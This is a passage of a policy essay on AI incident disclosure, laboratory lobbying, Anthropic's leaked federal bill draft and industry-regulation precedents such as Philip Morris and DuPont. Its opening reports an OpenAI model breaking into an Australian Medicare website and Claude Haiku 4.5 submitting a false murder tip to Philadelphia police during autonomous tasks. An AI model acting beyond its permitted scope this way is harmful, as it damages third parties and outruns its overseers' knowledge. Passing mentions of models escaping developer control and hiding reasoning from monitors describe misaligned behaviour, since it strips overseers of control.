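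OpenAI then sent the warning to an email address where members of the public report security problems. Services Australia's staff noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Australia's institutions were evidently not ready for such a warning, and OpenAI did not choose a channel that would get it to senior officials quickly.

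The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also described the attack in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

In the other case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found from the website's records that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

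In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the police's defence worked. Anthropic could hardly have known that it would, because it knew what its model had typed but not how the website sorted tips. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have wasted days of work or distressed a grieving family while the company was still reviewing its records.

Both companies found these incidents by searching their own records and then reported them. Without the companies, the Philadelphia police might never have learned where the tip came from. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified every American government body involved in its cases. But a laboratory has an obvious reason to hesitate before reporting its own failure, while a general warning about AI does it little harm and may even advertise its products. Its willingness to give such warnings is therefore poor evidence of how quickly it will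 report a break-in.

A legal deadline would make reporting depend less on goodwill. California gives developers 15 days to report the incidents its law covers. If a similar deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, and if OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But California's law might well not have covered the breach, as with the Hugging Face attack.

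### Who else could judge

Governments have started to test models themselves. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute was not getting pre-release access to frontier models in 2024, partly because it was difficult to coordinate with similar institutes in several countries. By December 2026 the institute had reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Laboratories have no commercial interest in publicising such a finding about their own products.

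Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Amodei suggested in 2023 that NIST should oversee the testing of AI models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and Brundage wanted Congress to fund it robustly when it still had that name. It focuses on standards and national security dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so it can check a laboratory's claims about a model but has no special knowledge of employment or the courts.

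METR, the non-profit that Amodei wants to embed in Anthropic, also studies models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that OpenAI's base models had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, on a measure of how well they predict text. This outside check was valuable, but it was possible only because OpenAI had just published the data.

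Independent testers also have problems. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Even perfect testers would know only about models. Most of the organisations that know about readiness, such as hospital inspectors, court administrators, central banks and statistical offices, are not usually thought of as AI experts. The Banque de France and Statistics Canada have already produced better evidence about young people's jobs than a laboratory could get from its usage data.

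None of these experts can decide how much harm is acceptable. One way to put that question to the public is a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss the question with each other and make a recommendation. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018. An assembly on AI could consider whether faster medical research is worth a higher risk of attacks on hospitals. It would have a better claim to answer than a company, which has no mandate to decide.

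The main difficulty with assemblies is that they are slow. More than a year passed between the Irish assembly's vote and the referendum, and a laboratory may release several new models in that time. An assembly would do better to settle general questions, such as how much disruption to hospitals people will tolerate, and leave testers and inspectors to apply the answers to each model.

Opinion polls are quicker but shallower. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

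These results make it hard to claim that the American public feels ready. They also weaken the excuse that a laboratory that favours a slower pace would be imposing an eccentric view on everyone else. But a majority can be wrong about a technical danger, and the Quinnipiac figure counts mildly uneasy and terrified people together. The polls also don't show what to fix first. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job, a child's schoolwork or human extinction, and each worry needs a different institution to address it.

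## What laboratories have lobbied for

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and the heads of several frontier laboratories now say much the same. Such statements commit a company to little. It commits itself further when it writes to a legislator about a particular bill, drafts its own or pays for an election campaign.

### Positions on the main measures

The table covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Where it shows a dash, companies may still have lobbied through trade associations, which can oppose a bill without any member signing a letter.

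| Measure | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, before adoption | – | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sign; xAI signs the safety chapter only | Meta refuses to sign |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments; Musk | Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Attempt to bar state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic opposes the bar | Google, Meta and Microsoft, reportedly; OpenAI seeks relief from state laws |
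| California SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic; OpenAI later counts itself a supporter | OpenAI asks for another way to comply |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time of signing | An Anthropic co-founder calls an earlier version too broad |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | – |
| Federal law, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI ask for compulsory testing | Anthropic's leaked draft limits state laws and the power to block a model |

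OpenAI asked for different things in Europe and America. In a September 2022 paper for EU officials, which TIME reported on the following June, the company argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. It did not want the AI Act to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar positions. The final Act has no such default and puts separate duties on these models. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license AI development. One can reconcile the two requests, since Altman wanted licences only above a certain level of capability. But OpenAI asked for stricter rules in the US, where the Senate had no licensing bill close to passing, than in the EU, which was well on the way to a law.

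OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Google and Meta also objected. Elon Musk supported the bill in a post on X, although it would have applied to his company, xAI.

Anthropic took longer to decide. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and focused on holding companies responsible for actual disasters instead of penalising them before any occurred. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

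Amodei described these negotiations in a post on X on 7 December 2026, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). By his account, every large AI company detested the bill, and Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. For several weeks he spent hours a day writing alternative versions, drafting most of the letter proposing amendments, and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided even the amended bill was too strict. He also says that one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

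Amodei is defending his own conduct in this account, but the 2024 letters support its main points. A company that only wanted to defeat the bill could have joined the others in opposing it. It is harder to say whether the strategy was wise, because the amendments weakened the bill and did not save it. Amodei partly blames safety advocates, who he says pushed a bill that was too strong and turned it into a partisan fight on social media. He thinks this helped create the coalition against regulation that Anthropic spent the next two years resisting.

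In 2024 Anthropic did not want California to penalise a developer before a disaster. Less than two years later, by June 2026, it wanted the federal government to be able to block a model before release. In his June essay, Amodei attributes the earlier position to uncertainty about AI's effects and to the politics of the time, when few policymakers or companies would consider anything but a laissez-faire approach. Safety advocates therefore asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. The dates fit this explanation, since the change came two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos.

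SB 53 was one of those modest measures. When it endorsed the bill in September 2025, Anthropic noted that it and its main rivals already published safety policies and system cards, and warned that without a law they might have growing incentives to cut back. A law that requires what a company already does adds little burden, but it stops the company from quietly dropping the practice later. Amodei now says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral.

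In August 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. A year later, Lehane listed California's SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That description is generous, because his letter had asked for an alternative to the state's requirements. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law, SB 315, is more convincing because that law requires a yearly outside audit, which California and New York do not.

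In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when Governor Hochul signed a narrower version that December.

The companies disagreed most about the attempt to bar state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies which voluntarily shared their models with the federal government should get relief from state rules. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to adopt a ten-year moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in The New York Times that month, calling ten years far too long given how fast AI was changing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposing it went against Anthropic's commercial interests. The company already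 had to follow its own safety policy and gained no advantage from fifty possible sets of state rules, and its opposition annoyed an administration that bought its products.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose now

Anthropic's June 2026 framework was the first proposal by a large laboratory to let government stop a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted to go beyond President Trump's executive order and make companies test for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. A companion economic proposal included wage insurance and a larger safety net.

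The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four companies that would qualify, including Anthropic, and perhaps a fifth, Meta. Government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

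Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers.

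According to its own summary, Anthropic's policy proposal called for "surgical" federal preemption that left states free to regulate child safety, consumer protection and everything else outside the federal law's specific safety functions. The company also told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law addressing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

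In November Amodei reorganised these ideas around five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The first two develop the June framework, and the other three go beyond it. In his December post he added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed, which is a clearer commitment to state authority than "surgical" preemption.

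OpenAI's federal blueprint would require an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before a frontier model is released. But CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

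Suppose five laboratories each release a model every two months, for a total of 30 a year, and each evaluation takes a team six weeks. A team can finish eight or nine evaluations a year, so CAISI would need four teams to evaluate every model. If Congress pays for only two, they can evaluate about 17 models, and laboratories may release the other 13 unevaluated. A company that supported this blueprint and then opposed CAISI's budget would therefore be withdrawing much of what it had offered.

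The institute also questions OpenAI's plan to rely on private assessors, who would have to build their profession from nothing. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government staff might be quicker and more independent.

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed and sent to the governor.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the duties |
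|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | The organisations |
| AB 1405 | Set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for children's use of companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
| AB 1864 | Make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards | Gene-synthesis companies |

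Three of the four bills put most of their duties on parties other than AI laboratories. They may still be good bills, since audits are of little use without rules for auditors, and screening DNA orders would help protect against a biological attack whichever model the attacker used. But endorsing them let OpenAI support regulation with little burden on itself, and the endorsements came too late to influence the wording.

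In the same post, Lehane said companies should have to give affected parties "prompt written notice" when a model breaks through another organisation's security during development. By then, OpenAI's security team had known for four weeks about the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics website, and the company told the agency responsible for the site the day after the post. Lehane may not have known about the case, but OpenAI was failing to meet a rule it was recommending to legislators. That failure is a stronger argument for a legal duty than any the post made.

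Anthropic's and OpenAI's preferences have conflicted directly in Massachusetts. Anthropic supported the state senate's bill, as did the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions in letters to lawmakers and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois. Lehane's September post says that OpenAI supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. These accounts are consistent if OpenAI wants audits on the Illinois model and nothing beyond that.

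Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states converge on common safeguards and Congress later makes them national. It benefits companies that would otherwise face many different audits. However, a state that wants stricter safeguards becomes an obstacle to the common standard, although Lehane adds that harmonisation should not prevent the requirements from changing.

### The leaked Anthropic draft

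On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, who had mostly regarded the company as an ally, harshly criticized the draft.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block the release or use of a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported the same damage and casualty thresholds. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

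Evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the laboratory they assessed, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it.

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies blocking a model | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe from one of three sources |
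| Choice of evaluators | A rating and assignment system to prevent shopping around | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Evaluators' finances | No financial ties to the developer | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a federal regime at least as strict | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

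The draft lacks the June framework's system for rating and assigning evaluators, which is probably a bigger change than the payments that attracted attention. Developers would also have hired their evaluators under the June framework, and somebody has to pay for the work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects that, without the rating and assignment system, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

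The word "imminent" matters even more. If the Commerce Department estimated that a model had a 5% chance of enabling a $100 billion attack on the power grid in the next two years, the expected damage would be $5 billion, five times the draft's threshold. A judge might still find that a 5% chance over two years is not imminent, which would let the company release the model.

Critics measured the draft against the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. That bill is itself fairly moderate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group said at the time that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

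*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills require outside evaluation and would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. But the FRONTIER Act provides for standards or licences for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so once the state laws were gone, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, said a law that overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time".

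Hashim also finds the court procedure one-sided. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

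The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praises its provisions on company security and on what to do when a model escapes or AI research becomes automated. A laboratory knows things about these subjects that a congressional office doesn't. The weak provisions mostly concern how much power government should have over the company, where the laboratory's expertise is less useful and its interests are more directly at stake.

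### Cimino's and Amodei's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. He said the draft put the June framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked how that might look, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and disputes most of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

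Cimino largely conceded the point on preemption. He said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with a "very strong federal standard", and that the company would revise the wording so that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing an AI law that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Mowshowitz answers that the draft was not a very strong federal standard, so by Anthropic's own rule it should not have overridden any state safety laws.

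Cimino defended the use of courts, comparing the procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz noted that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He would go further and let the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible. Their disagreement is partly about speed. A court is a reasonable safeguard if it can act within hours, but it would be of little use if it took a month, because agents can break into a company over a weekend.

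Cimino said Anthropic had taken the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds from California law and that it was "probably time" to reconsider them. California uses these figures mostly to decide what companies must assess and report. Thresholds this high may be reasonable for that purpose, but they are less suited to deciding when government may intervene, because it should be able to act before the harm becomes that large.

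In his December post, Amodei accepts responsibility for two mistakes. He says Anthropic should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) highlights his admission that he had never read the draft. In the 凤凰网 translation, Amodei explains that the draft was a quick, practical effort and not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a serious attempt, he says, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he did with SB 1047 in California.

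This makes bad faith less likely but is not very reassuring. Congressional staff who received the draft could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had not read it or did not regard it as important, and some might have copied its clauses into a bill.

Amodei also argues for involving the courts because an agency tends to be more rigorous when it must justify itself to a judge. He says an agency with unlimited discretion to block models never has to follow a disciplined procedure and may become lax about what it approves, so a rule that sounds strict can be lenient in practice. He says Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models helps it notice such effects, and he asks critics not to dismiss these points automatically as self-interest.

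This is a fair argument for making officials give reasons, but it does not support the rest of the draft's procedure. A law could require the department to publish its reasons and still let it block a model at once, with the company free to challenge the order in court the following week. Training models also gives no one special insight into how agencies behave, which administrative lawyers have studied for much longer than Anthropic has existed.

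Hashim and Mowshowitz suspect a simpler explanation, that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government after its treatment by the Pentagon. That motive would be self-interested but reasonable, since a company that has lost business because an official disliked its terms has good cause to want a judge involved before another official can stop its products. But the same clause would also make it harder for a responsible official to stop a reckless laboratory's products.

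Amodei insists that Anthropic asks for the same things in private as in its published proposals. The leak gave outsiders one of their few chances to check. The private text included compulsory evaluation and a power to block models, which no company secretly opposed to regulation would have volunteered. But it was weaker than the public framework on every point in the table, and every difference favoured the developer.

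### Congress after the leak

The dispute mattered because Congress was unusually close to acting. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Around 23 October, Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold.

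If that is right, one company's objections were enough to delay a bill that the majority leader supported. The report is good evidence that Anthropic had influence, but it does not show what the company wanted. Anthropic may have held out for stronger safety rules, narrower preemption, or the protections in its own draft.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points out that the politics will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Democratic leaders have called for an AI bill, though the White House may resist it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

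Amodei says he will now lobby personally, in Washington and in the states. He doubts that Anthropic will draft a full text again, and may instead offer an informal framework that members of Congress can borrow from. The company will support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills match the five principles, so outsiders can check its positions against them. If Anthropic opposes a bill with embedded evaluators and a 60-day waiting period, its critics will have a much better case than they have now.

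### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. These reports show that the laboratories' yearly spending has grown quickly but is still small compared with that of an established technology company.

| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | About $3.1 million |
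| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | About $3.0 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | About $26.3 million |

Both laboratories spent about eleven times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2023. Meta spent more than four times their combined total, though much of that went to lobbying on subjects other than AI.

The reports list the bills and issues that lobbyists worked on, but they do not have to state whether the company supported or opposed a bill. In 2025 Anthropic fought the moratorium on state AI laws while OpenAI sought relief from such laws, and their totals for the year are almost identical. A reader could not tell from the disclosures alone which company took which position. The totals also leave out executives' essays and speeches, and lobbying in state capitals, where most American AI law has come from.

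Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI, started in August 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million that year. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports congressional candidates who want AI safety rules. Anthropic later raised its contribution to $40 million, roughly a third of Leading the Future's planned budget and about thirteen times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta has its own super PACs for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February that they had a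 budget of $65 million.

Amodei presents Anthropic's donations as defence against Leading the Future. The timing supports him, since the super PAC had existed for half a year before Anthropic first gave to Public First Action. But the donations also helped candidates who might later vote on rules for Anthropic and its competitors, which is a conflict of interest even if the purpose was defensive.

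In November, Brockman joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence, yet he had given money to Leading the Future, a group that works to elect opponents of strict AI laws. He may have changed his mind during 2026, as OpenAI says it did about several California bills. Or he may want a single, light national law and see Leading the Future as the way to get it. His donations are consistent with either explanation, and because they were personal, they are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

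The two sides spent against each other in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025 because of the Act. By late February 2026 it had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements against him, while a super PAC linked to Public First Action was spending $450,000 in his support. Some of the attacks concerned his earlier job at the data company Palantir rather than AI policy.

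The RAISE Act covers only a handful of large developers, yet its sponsor faced more than a million dollars of hostile advertising within months of the governor's signature. A legislator elsewhere considering a similar bill might drop it for fear of the same attacks, without ever meeting a lobbyist, and no disclosure form would record the effect. Money spent defending sponsors may reduce this fear, but it also encourages legislators to check which AI company will defend them before they introduce a bill.

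The money did not secure Bores's agreement with Anthropic. Hashim links to him as one of the critics of the company's leaked draft, eight months after a group with Anthropic funding had helped his campaign. One independent-minded politician is weak evidence, but the case counts against the view that donations reliably secure agreement.

A company's letters and drafts reveal more about its aims than how much it spends, and laboratories could easily publish them. Anthropic's draft circulated in Congress without the public's knowledge until Politico reported on it. Within four days, lawyers and campaigners had found its main weaknesses and the company had promised to rewrite the clause on state laws.

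## What happened when industries asked to be regulated

Outsiders could judge Anthropic's draft bill because somebody leaked it. They know far more about how the cigarette company Philip Morris lobbied for regulation of its own products, because a 1998 legal settlement led to the release of its internal files. Three other precedents turned out very differently: DuPont's support for a treaty to protect the ozone layer, a meeting at which biologists agreed to restrict their own research, and the crypto exchange FTX's campaign for an American law on crypto trading.

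### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to regulate tobacco. Philip Morris and four other companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Soon after winning, Philip Morris announced that it supported regulation. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, studied about 3,000 internal documents to find out why.

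Philip Morris told the public that it supported FDA regulation because it wanted predictable rules. It then tested various explanations on 12 focus groups, whose members found business reasons more believable than moral ones. Steve Parrish, a senior executive, gave the board a fuller account in March 2001, when he presented regulation as part of a plan to make the company look like a normal, legitimate corporation. A company poll that month found that 50% of adults viewed it unfavourably, but only 35% did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. The company also expected Congress to pass some law eventually, and thought the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder one than a later Democratic Congress.

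Philip Morris's lawyers drafted model bills, and its lobbyists gave members of Congress language to use. Parrish told The Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with one House bill and did not back it, while its public relations firm was apparently preparing talking points for the bill's sponsor. Other tobacco companies opposed the bill, and one of Philip Morris's lawyers told a congressman that their opposition would keep people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". When a company asks for regulation, its rivals' objections are therefore weak evidence that the regulation would hurt the company.

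The table compares what Philip Morris wanted in about 2001 with what Congress enacted in June 2009.

| Subject | Philip Morris's position | The 2009 law |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Graphic warnings on half of the front and back |
| Nicotine | The FDA may not eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Banned unless the FDA approves the claim |
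| "Reduced risk" products | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judge them by the effect on the whole population |
| State powers | Keep the existing federal limits on states | States may restrict marketing but not set product standards |

Philip Morris endorsed the law although it had lost on warnings, labels and the test for new products. By then it had spent years bargaining with health groups that wanted much more, and Democrats controlled Congress.

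Philip Morris still gained a good deal from the law. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. New products needed approval, but cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 did not. Rivals nicknamed the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after the company's main brand. Glantz and colleagues also think the health groups settled for too little, because the groups accepted terms negotiated when Republicans seemed likely to dominate for years and did not reopen them after the 2008 election.

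Putting the law into practice has been slow. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, a court struck down the FDA's graphic warnings in 2012 after cigarette companies sued. The agency finalised new ones in 2020, but the companies won another postponement in December 2022. The delay probably led to more deaths from smoking. *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings*, a modelling study, estimates that introducing the warnings in 2012 might have averted a third more deaths than the later start it modelled.

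Congress also banned most cigarette flavourings but exempted menthol after industry lobbying (Romeo-Stuppy, *The proposed rule of the FDA banning menthol as a characterizing flavor*, 2022). Health groups petitioned the FDA in 2013 to ban menthol too, but the agency did not propose a ban until 2022. It received 175,000 comments, 97% of them form letters against the ban. Nearly half of the letters shared wording with campaigns by Reynolds American or by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company (The Examination, *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments*, 2026). The FDA shelved the ban, and in 2026 it loosened its regulation of new vapes and nicotine pouches, which current and former officials said could put hundreds more products on the market (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*).

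The public may have gained too. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022. But smoking had been falling for decades, and taxes, smoke-free laws and vaping all contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the law caused.

Philip Morris asked for regulation decades after scientists had shown that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 2006 a federal judge found that it and other companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public. AI laboratories are asking much earlier, a lot of the evidence against them comes from their own disclosures, and AI has large benefits that cigarettes lack. But Philip Morris shows that a company can sincerely want an agency to regulate it and still fight much of what the agency tries to do. Legislators who accept a laboratory's help in passing a law should expect its lawyers to contest the rules that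 follow.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a hazard. It then spent a decade arguing that the evidence fell short, and it cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely.

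In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole a year earlier, and an environmental group had sued the US government to make it act. DuPont preferred a treaty to an American law that would not bind its foreign competitors. In a 1997 article on the company's strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe put more weight on profit. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so hardly anyone would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell whatever replaced them.

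The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Three senators then asked DuPont to keep its 1975 promise and stop production altogether. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March 1988 because he did not think the evidence justified it. Eleven days later, an expert panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

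Governments later turned the 50% cut into a near-total ban. According to a UN scientific assessment published in January 2023, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040. DuPont gained a market for its substitutes. Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down. Of the four precedents, this one had the best outcome, even though DuPont acted partly for profit.

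Three differences weaken the comparison with AI. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell the same customers something else, whereas a laboratory that stops building frontier models has no safer product that does the same job. Scientists could measure ozone from the ground and from satellites without DuPont's permission, but they need access from the developer to learn what an unreleased AI model can do. Thirteen years passed between the chemists' warning and the treaty, and most people at the laboratories think governments have less time than that to act on AI.

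### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research in the US, to write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, scientists did hold off on those experiments.

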